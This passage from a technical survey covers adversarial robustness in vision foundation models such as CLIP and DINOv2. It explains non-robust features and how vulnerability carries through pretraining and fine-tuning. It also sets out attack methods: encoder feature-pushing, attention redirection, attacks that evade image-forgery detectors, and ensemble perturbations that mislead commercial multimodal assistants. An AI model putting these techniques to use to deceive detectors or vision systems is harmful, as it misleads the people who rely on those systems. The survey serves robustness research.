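The two runs differed only in their images, so the data can determine whether ordinary training produces a robust network. The robustness still came from adversarial training, because the images had been changed using an adversarially trained network.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify normal images. It had four steps.

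1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Use PGD to perturb the image slightly until a clean-trained network classifies it as a cat. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly.
3. Store the perturbed image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

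The target class was random in one version and depended on the true class in the other, where every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible content of the second version would call real dogs cats and score close to zero.

The new network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the normal data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, it classified 87.9% correctly with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

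This could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since separate networks trained on similar data would pick up the same non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-target set with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and trained five architectures on it. Attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled the architectures that learned most from this set more often than the others.

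### Objections to the relabelling experiment

*Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the assigned label, but pushing the image towards the target class can create a slight correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images with the random-target set, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. With the fixed-target set it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Ilyas and his coauthors answered that they had built the fixed-target set to deal with this problem. Its robust features point to the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

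*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations. Wallace trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the data), reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images that the first had got wrong reached 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network and that the second partly copies it (distillation). The reply was that copying yields an accurate network only if the copied features are useful on real images. Wallace's labels were also a network's own mistakes, whereas a fixed rule determined the labels in the fixed-target set, so any information that helped the new network there had to come through the perturbations.

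The most damaging objection to a broad reading of the experiment came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which showed that a perturbation can fool one network without containing anything that another network can use. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Each step makes the target class more likely on the attacked network and the true class more likely on the others. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment, a network trained on the new perturbations reached 2.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD perturbations.

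Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all white (every pixel $+1$) or all black (every pixel $-1$), with noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands perturbations of up to 0.9. After a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one epoch. Fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable, which agrees with the role of label noise in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

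*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts both results. It says the original claim was that fixing other faults in a model will not remove the vulnerability while useful non-robust features remain. The claim was never meant to imply that all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features, or that the data alone cause the vulnerability. The response also uses Nakkiran's result to argue against Wallace's explanation. Nakkiran's images carry labels that match the attacked network's predictions, as PGD's do, yet a new network trained on them doesn't recover what the attacked network had learned.

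It is harder to determine which of the two sources matters more. Engstrom and colleagues reported that networks trained on their fixed-target set learned the non-robust features more strongly than the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD runs gave mixed results. Under the ℓ2 norm, the new network classified 33.2% of normal images correctly and assigned 27.3% to the class suggested by the visible content of its training set. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so visible content had the greater influence.

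Later work has questioned what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether a network could learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if they were as useful as natural features. The question matters for CLIP and DINOv2 because they did not learn from class labels, whereas the networks that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their datasets did.

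### Weakness inherited from pretraining

A network that starts from a pretrained encoder can also inherit non-robust features from the encoder's pretraining dataset. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a target dataset with one pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned. They used six photograph datasets and made a seventh of noisy letter images. Attacks were limited to 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, evidently on the 0–255 scale, since on a 0–1 scale that would let an attacker turn any image a uniform grey. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the seven datasets.

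| Dataset | From scratch: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 5.6 | 89.8 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 56.0 | 3.5 | 92.0 | 27.9 | 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 3.5 | 81.3 | 18.6 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 95.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Letters | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Under ten-step PGD, the pretrained network was less robust than the one trained from scratch on every dataset. AutoAttack gives different results on most of the photographs. Both networks fail almost completely on pets and cars, and the pretrained network does better on flowers. The letters give the clearest evidence that vulnerability is inherited from pretraining, because both networks classify them almost perfectly without an attack, but only the one trained from scratch withstands one. Freezing the ImageNet encoder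 and training only a last layer made the network even less robust, leaving 3.4% accuracy under PGD on pets and 0% on CIFAR-10 and the letters.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the weakness. They used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely the activations of two networks vary together across images. On most of the datasets, the fine-tuned network resembled the ImageNet network more than it resembled the one trained from scratch. They also computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern that misleads a network on most images. Patterns computed on the ImageNet network greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected those trained from scratch. On the letters, the fine-tuned network was vulnerable to universal perturbations from the start of fine-tuning. The patterns that fooled it looked like noise, while those for the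 network trained from scratch showed recognisable edges of the target letter.

Fine-tuning can itself add a weakness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a clean-trained vision transformer with ordinary training and repeatedly tested it along the way with PGD attacks at 1/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after about 400 updates and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. All seven fine-tuning methods they tried produced this rise and fall, including some that update only a small share of the weights. They suggest that the model first reuses fairly robust pretrained features and then learns non-robust ones from the new dataset. The curves are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not control which features the model learned.

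### When a robust encoder stays robust

A new classifier might inherit robustness as well as weakness from a pretrained encoder. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze an adversarially trained encoder, trained a new last layer on clean images only, and compared the result with a clean-trained encoder. Both encoders were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, with a last layer trained for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 90.5% with the clean-trained encoder and 88.3% with the robust one. Under 20-step PGD at 5/255, accuracy was 0.01% and 22.7% respectively. The architecture, pretraining images and last layer's training data were the same for both, so adversarial pretraining accounts for the difference.

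Some of the robustness was lost in the transfer to a new task. The robust encoder's own ImageNet classifier kept about 27% accuracy under the same attack, and a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself reached 53.1%. The loss was smaller when the original and new tasks were similar. With an encoder trained on half the classes of CIFAR-100, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 25.2% when the new layer classified images from the same classes and 15.9% when it classified images from the other half.

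Shafahi and colleagues also retrained more and more of a robust network on clean images, starting from the last layer. Robustness held when they retrained only the final layers and dropped suddenly as they included earlier ones. This fits the bound by Nern and colleagues, which applies when the encoder stays fixed. Retraining the whole network tended to erase its robustness, although methods designed to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks could preserve much of it. With very few training images per class, the frozen robust encoder gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning, but with more data, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy.

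Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked a similar question about common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, which are not chosen to fool a model. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on heavily altered images, and a small Swin transformer with no special training. With the encoders frozen and a new object detector on top, noise cut the score by 36% for the ordinary ResNet, 16% for the better of the two specially trained ResNets and 18% for Swin. After they retrained the whole network, Swin lost least on object detection and on segmentation, which labels every pixel, but the ordinary ResNet lost least on CIFAR-10. Full retraining therefore weakened the benefit of special training more than that of Swin's architecture, at least for these two kinds of network.

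That paper claims in a heading that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness to downstream tasks. The experiment behind this claim fine-tuned four such networks and tested them only on corrupted images, so it didn't measure whether they still resisted attacks. The network that did best on corrupted ImageNet images lost the most on the new tasks, which shows that robustness to corruptions on ImageNet is a poor guide to robustness to corruptions elsewhere.

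### Adversarial fine-tuning from a clean-trained encoder

Training only the last layer on top of a frozen, clean-trained encoder can add little robustness, but adversarial fine-tuning can change the encoder too. Some earlier work held that the result would be poor unless the encoder was already robust. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six clean-trained encoders and five small datasets. At a constant perturbation budget of 4/255, fine-tuning often failed even on clean images. Training under attack delayed when the network began to learn the new task. On Aircraft, a dataset of closely similar aeroplane models, a Swin transformer made no real progress until after epoch 30 of 50.

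Their remedy changes only the budget during training, which is zero for the first 12 epochs, rises steadily until epoch 37 and then stays at its full value. The table compares versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under ten steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD at 4/255, both in per cent.

| Encoder and training budget | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
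|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, constant | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Clean-trained, rising | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| CLIP, constant | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 |
| CLIP, rising | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Adversarially trained, constant | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |

If the tests had used only a constant budget, clean pretraining would have appeared to cause failures that came largely from the fine-tuning method. With the rising budget, clean-trained encoders matched or exceeded the robust encoder's clean accuracy in most comparisons. Their robust accuracy was usually lower, by 24 points on Aircraft for the ordinary ConvNeXt. CLIP was an exception on Cars, with a robust accuracy of 74.1% compared with 68.4% for the robust encoder. CLIP's pretraining differs in both data and objective, so this comparison does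 not isolate the reason.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers more encoders. It tests 40 pretrained models with two adversarial training losses, three fine-tuning methods and six datasets, and ranks them by accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under AutoAttack in three norms. After 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, the best model was a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k with ordinary supervised training, and the best robustly pretrained model came ninth. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, or changed only the last layer, robustly pretrained models took the first three places. The perturbation budget stayed constant throughout training, so a constant budget does not always lead to the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues saw. The benchmark tuned learning rates and other settings separately for each configuration, which may partly explain the difference.

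The ranking does not separate the effect of robust pretraining from that of the amount of pretraining data. The five robustly pretrained encoders had learned from the 1,000-class ImageNet, and the top-ranked model from a set roughly ten times larger. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 90 million parameters, far fewer than DINOv3. To isolate the effect of clean pretraining on an encoder such as CLIP, researchers would have to retrain it on the same images and captions with adversarial perturbations, using several times the original compute.

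## Attack measurements on released models and on systems built from them

Anyone can download CLIP or DINOv2 and attack it with full knowledge of its weights. Such attacks measure how badly the model fails, and they don't rely on simplified data or specially built networks. They rarely show why it fails.

### White-box attacks on undefended encoders

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested undefended CLIP as the baseline for a new defence. Their main model was ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, here 16 pixels wide, and represents each one with a vector called a patch token. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information about the whole image.

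The attack was ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 0.5 |
| STL-10 (ten classes, larger photographs) | 97.5 | 4.8 |
| Pets | 88.9 | 0.0 |
| Food | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| PCAM (tissue slides, two classes) | 48.4 | 7.4 |
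| Average of 16 datasets | 63.6 | 1.0 |

CLIP's highest accuracy under attack was on PCAM, but this is little evidence of robustness because CLIP does no better than guessing on the clean slides. At a perturbation size of 4/255, both PGD and a targeted attack from AutoAttack reduced average accuracy to 0.0% in all four groups of datasets.

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so a tester has to add a classifier. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, kept the smallest DINOv2 frozen and trained one output layer to classify PascalVOC photographs and another to segment them. A white-box attack on the classifier cut its accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0%. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and fixed the overall size of the change at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. This ratio is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change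 on the 0–255 scale, so $r$ was about 2.5.

Models built to resist attacks can keep some accuracy at budgets where these failures occur. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of such models. Eleven of them kept between 38.8% and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, a budget at which undefended CLIP keeps none.

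### What a measured accuracy proves

Each successful perturbation is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the model. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy to 0%, no later attack can change that result for the images tested. The result also holds at every larger budget, because a perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255. Any accuracy above zero is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

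Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack, so testing with only one or two attacks can make a model look fairly robust when it is not. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared several attacks on the same CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder at a perturbation size of 8/255. Two attacks without access to gradients left zero-shot ImageNet accuracy at about 43%. The single-step FGSM attack left it at 6.7%, and several iterative gradient attacks reduced it to 0%.

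The differences are smaller for the RobustBench models, but they can still change a ranking. One convolutional network scored 48.4% under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A small transformer scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the stronger attack reversed their order.

This uncertainty also affects comparisons between newer systems. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used white-box PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. Llama had lower clean accuracy but lost less of it under attack. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the size of the drop under this attack, and Llama might not keep its advantage under a better one.

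### Model size and training data

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined whether models resist attacks better when they are larger or trained on more data. They tested 36 models on ImageNet classification, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after an attack alters them.

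Zimmerli and colleagues used six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of translucent geometric masks, pasted-in objects, common corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same classes. None used the model's gradients, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the change. Some of the masks are obvious, but six volunteers still identified more than 93% of the images under one of the most effective masks.

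Fitting data and model size separately, they found that a tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of 3.16 percentage points in the success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.39. But the larger models also tended to have more training data. A joint fit gave

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

The first fit predicts an improvement of about 13 points from the smallest dataset to the largest, while the joint fit predicts only 2. Most of the apparent benefit of more data was therefore associated with model size. Neither coefficient isolates a causal effect, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, training objective and how their images were selected.

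Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. Their main example is the largest DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%. The joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size. However, the large SigLIP models, image-text encoders from Google, had almost as low a rate with about 155 times as much data and a different training method. Careful selection may have helped DINOv2, but it can't be the only way to get a lower rate than the formula predicts.

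Increasing model size helped much less against worst-case attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues at 1/255, accuracy on datasets of closely related classes fell from 71.8% to 0.3% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 84.2% to 0.3% for the larger ViT-L/14. Pulfer and colleagues attacked four sizes of DINOv2 on image retrieval, where the system ranks a collection by similarity to a query photograph. On the easy queries, the score (mean average precision, out of 100) fell from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest model and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest, which has about 54 times as many parameters but still failed on most queries.

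Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks. Their results for SigLIP 2 do not establish its worst-case robustness, and the white-box results for DINOv2 do not establish how robust DINOv3 is to such attacks.

### Ordinary distortions and worst-case perturbations

A model can cope with blur, compression and changes of lighting and still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation. Suppose that $P(x,k)$ is an image after an edit of strength $k$, such as JPEG compression at quality $k$. A corruption test measures

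$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[L(f(P(x,k)),y)\big],\qquad\text{whereas an attack seeks}\qquad\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y).$$

The first is an average over a short list of edits. The second is a search over every pixel value at once.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the effect of nine edits on six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders. For each image and edit, they took the two versions whose features differed most and calculated

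$$\frac{1-\min_{k_1,k_2}\cos\big(g(P(x,k_1)),\,g(P(x,k_2))\big)}{2},$$

where $g$ is the encoder. The result is 0 if the edit never changes the direction of the features and 1 if it can reverse it. This is a worst case too, but over a single setting. Five evenly spaced strengths were enough for a closely related measure to level off, so they used five for each edit.

They judged the encoders generally not robust even to these edits, and found that the vision transformers in CLIP were more robust than ResNets of similar size. Accuracy fell moderately by the standards of adversarial attacks. For example, blurring an image as if through rough glass reduced the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

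Pulfer and colleagues tested a PascalVOC classifier built on the small DINOv2 against ordinary image changes and a white-box attack. Its accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50, 94.5% after heavy blurring, and 87.9% with the photographs upside down. The white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, although it changed the pixels far less than turning the photographs upside down did.

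A partial explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, in which random changes mostly cancel out while an attack's changes add up. Blur and compression follow fixed patterns, so they are not random, but nobody chose those patterns to match a particular encoder's gradient.

### Attacking a system through its encoder

A company may keep its classifier secret and still build it on an encoder that the attacker can download. The attacker can then ignore the task and move the encoder's features as far as possible from where they were. With $g$ for the encoder and $\mu$ for its average feature vector over a set of ordinary images, Pulfer and colleagues solve

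$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(g(x+\delta)-\mu,\;g(x)-\mu\big).$$

The attack needs no label, no text and no knowledge of the layers that the company added. It works in three steps.

1. Run a set of ordinary images through the encoder and average their features to get $\mu$.
2. Compute the features of the image to be attacked and subtract $\mu$.
3. Run 50 steps of PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the new centred features and the original ones.

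Subtracting the average matters because some encoders give all images similar features. Suppose an image has two features, 10 and 1, and the first is about 10 for every image. Changing the second from 1 to −1 reverses what distinguishes this image from the others, but the cosine similarity between the original and changed features is still 0.98. If the shared 10 is subtracted first, the similarity is −1.

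The attack directly seeks a large movement of the features, measured by angle. This is a sensible target because Nern and colleagues' bound grows with the distance that an attacker can move the features.

The table compares the encoder attack with white-box attacks on each task, for the small DINOv2 on PascalVOC at 40 decibels. The segmentation score is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. Both scores are out of 100.

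| Target of the attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| The classifier | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| The segmentation layer | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Attacking the patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. An attack on the segmentation layer did far less damage to classification, so a perturbation not designed for a particular task can be more dangerous when several systems share an encoder.

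Pulfer and colleagues used the same method on CLIP and on PaliGemma, in which a language model generates text from the features of a SigLIP encoder. They attacked only the encoder, which takes far less computation than running the language model as well. The CIDEr scores in the table measure how closely a caption resembles captions written by people.

| System and task | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
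|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot classification | Accuracy (%) | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| PaliGemma, captions | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| PaliGemma, yes/no questions | Accuracy (%) | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| PaliGemma, number questions | Accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 38.7 |
| PaliGemma, other questions | Accuracy (%) | 76.9 | 41.6 |

One attacked photograph of dogs near a fire hydrant produced a caption about a cat eating a dead mouse. Performance fell least on yes/no questions, partly because a model can still guess the answer when it misreads the image. *Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that such a system is hard to protect by adversarial training, because its encoder is frozen and changing the encoder would mean retraining the whole system.

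Pulfer and colleagues concede that their perturbations do not survive simple transformations such as resizing or flipping. A system that resizes uploaded images may therefore destroy the perturbations by accident. An attacker who knows about the resizing could account for it when computing the perturbation, but Pulfer and colleagues did not test this.

### Redirecting attention

Silva and colleagues attacked a mechanism inside the encoder as well as its output. In a transformer, each token updates itself by taking a weighted average of information from the others. These weights, called attention, form a matrix $A$ for each of several parallel units, or heads. Silva and colleagues compare the clean matrix $A$ with the attacked matrix $A'$ in the last layer, and minimise

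$$\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c}A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $r$ and $c$ over the patch tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens including the class token. The sum is large when the attacked image leads each patch to draw on the same patches as before. Lowering it moves the attention to patches that previously had little influence. A second term pushes the encoder's features away from their original values.

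Whether attacking features or attention works better depends on the task. On ImageNet-style photographs at 2/255, attacking the features of a vision transformer classifier succeeded 97.9% of the time, and attacking its attention succeeded 86.4% of the time. On captioning with BLIP-2, an image-to-text model with a CLIP encoder, attacking attention at 8/255 cut the CIDEr score from 1.29 to 0.08, while attacking features cut it to 0.19 (PaliGemma's clean score would be 1.314 on this scale).

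Segmentation with the small DINOv2 followed the same pattern. The overlap score fell from 0.420 to 0.008 under the attention attack and to 0.026 under the feature attack. Silva and colleagues reason that captions and segmentation depend on where things are, which attention helps to track, while classification depends mostly on a summary of the whole image. For depth estimation, however, an attack designed for the task raised the typical error from 0.49 to 2.60, while the attention attack raised it only to 1.50.

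### Image-forgery detectors

Anyone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph has a motive to attack the systems that detect generated images. Many of these detectors consist of a small classifier on a frozen public encoder. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors of this kind with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using test images from nine generators and real photographs.

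Their attacker knows the encoder but not the classifier, and so trains a substitute. The substitute has two layers. One processes CLIP's text features for "The image is real" and "The image is fake", and the other processes the encoder's image features. Training brings each image close to the correct sentence. If $v$ is the processed image vector, $t_y$ the vector for the correct sentence and $t_{1-y}$ the vector for the wrong one, PGD then maximises

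$$\|v-t_y\|_2-\|v-t_{1-y}\|_2 .$$

The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack changed the detector's answer.

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD on the whole detector | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Substitute classifier | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| Pushing the encoder's features away | 50 | 51 | 28 |

Pushing the features away worked only about half as often as using a substitute classifier, probably because a detector has just two answers. Moving the features a long way doesn't change the detector's answer if they stay on the same side of the boundary. A classifier with many classes has a wrong answer in most directions. Nern and colleagues' result is consistent with such cases.

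With a substitute trained on only 100 real and 100 fake images, the attack still succeeded against the CLIP detector 98.5% of the time. The success rate was 70% when the attacker trained on a different dataset and did not know how the defender had altered the training images.

The DINOv2 detector was harder to fool. Musso and colleagues suggest that its self-supervised training produces more stable features and leaves fewer sharp gradients for an attack to follow. But a weak attack could also explain the result, since the white-box attack succeeded only 62% of the time even with full knowledge of the detector. That attack used 14 steps, while Pulfer and colleagues used 50 and reduced a DINOv2 classifier to 0% accuracy. The two studies also differ in task and classifier, so running many more steps on the same forgery detector would help to distinguish the two explanations.

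### After the user fine-tunes the encoder

All these systems leave the encoder unchanged. If a user retrains it, a perturbation computed on the public version has to transfer to a different network. Pulfer and colleagues tested this with encoders they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, and used an easy ten-class subset for the attack.

Under the encoder attack, DINOv2's accuracy was 0.2% with only a new linear classifier, 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Two other self-supervised encoders gave similar results, with 14.0% and 15.6% after LoRA and 84.5% and 87.3% after full fine-tuning.

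An earlier study had found less protection. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, used an attack by Rezaei and colleagues that drives the public encoder's features towards an extreme target:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-t\|_2^2 ,$$

where $t$ is 1,000 in one coordinate and zero in all the others. They computed the perturbations on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and tried them on networks for five smaller datasets. The attack succeeded on 86–96% of images when the user had trained only the last layer, on 14–89% after full fine-tuning, and on 3–7% when the user had trained the network from scratch.

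The amount of fine-tuning may explain much of the disagreement with Pulfer and colleagues. ImageNet has over a million training images, while the datasets in Chin and colleagues' older study have between 20 and 100 per class, and fine-tuning on so few images tends to change the network less. Chin and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often on networks whose weights or features had moved further from the pretrained ones. They also used a very large perturbation budget, 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102/255. Their experiment therefore shows that weaknesses can survive fine-tuning, but not that an attacker could have exploited them with imperceptible perturbations.

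Training from scratch avoided the attack but was much less accurate than fine-tuning, with clean accuracy of 51.9% compared with 77.2% on a dataset of human actions. Renofeation, the method the paper is named after, is meant to avoid the attack while keeping the accuracy of fine-tuning. It starts from random weights and trains the new network to reproduce the pretrained encoder's features on the user's images. It also randomly drops some of the features during training and averages the weights over many stages, to keep the network from copying the encoder too exactly. Chin and colleagues report clean accuracy competitive with fine-tuning and much lower attack success.

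In tests of the separate ingredients, copying the features alone provided most of the gain in clean accuracy. Also initializing the network from the pretrained weights added little accuracy and made it much more vulnerable.

The protection applies only to perturbations computed on the public encoder. An attacker who obtains the finished network can attack it directly. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18s, trained from scratch on pets and cars, failed almost completely under such an attack.

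### From public encoders to commercial models

Perturbations usually succeed much less often when the target uses a different encoder. In the forgery study, about 56% of attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin, but only 8–10% transferred from either to DINOv2. Attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. Silva and colleagues found even weaker transfer in a test that matched photographs with captions. Their combined attack, computed on a CLIP transformer, caused errors in 2–6% of searches for the right caption on three other image-text models, including a CLIP with a convolutional encoder.

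Attackers do better by computing one perturbation on several encoders at once. They choose a target image $x_t$ that shows something else and maximise the average similarity between the two images' features over $M$ public encoders:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}\big(g_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(x_t)\big).$$

A perturbation that works on several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues reported a success rate of over 90% for this kind of attack against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, then among OpenAI's strongest models.

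Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested a newer version of the attack on more recent commercial models. They used three versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and the encoder of an open multimodal model. A separate network, trained on many pairs of images, produced an initial perturbation, which they then improved with 300 gradient steps.

The perturbation budget was 16/255. The commercial model described both the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the rating was at least 0.5. Each row of the table gives success rates in per cent over 1,000 image pairs.

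| Test images | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train the guessing network | 36.8 | 72.1 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet, other classes | 37.6 | 70.0 | 47.0 |
| ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs | 17.3 | 49.6 | 36.1 |

The learned first guess helped but was not essential. With random starting points, the success rates in the first row were 31.9%, 69.1% and 45.5%.

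The studies used different attacks and models, and success depends heavily on the image pairs, as the ObjectNet results show, so the fall from over 90% does not measure progress in defending commercial models. Shahgir and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it low, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length about an image.

The budget matters at least as much. A budget of 16/255 lets each pixel value change by about 6% of its full range in either direction, which is 16 times the change that defeats CLIP in a white-box attack. Shahgir and colleagues tested open models using three encoders and random starting points, and the success rate fell from 61.6% to 22.5% when they halved the budget to 8/255.

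On the other hand, these attacks succeed only if the model describes the content of one particular target image. A description that is wrong in some other way counts as a failed attack, so the share of images that a commercial model misdescribes could be higher than the table suggests.

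## Transfer benchmarks and the case for keeping clean-trained models

CLIP and DINOv2 fail almost completely under white-box attack, but developers still build systems with them, mainly because these encoders classify ordinary images from new tasks very accurately, often with few or no labelled examples. Defences added after training make sense only if that accuracy is worth keeping and hard to get another way.

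### Measuring transfer performance

A transfer benchmark tests one pretrained encoder on many datasets, such as pet breeds, textures and scenes. On each dataset, researchers can use zero-shot classification, fit a linear classifier to frozen features, or fine-tune the whole network. Some also train the same architecture from random weights on that dataset alone, which separates the benefit of pretraining from that of the architecture.

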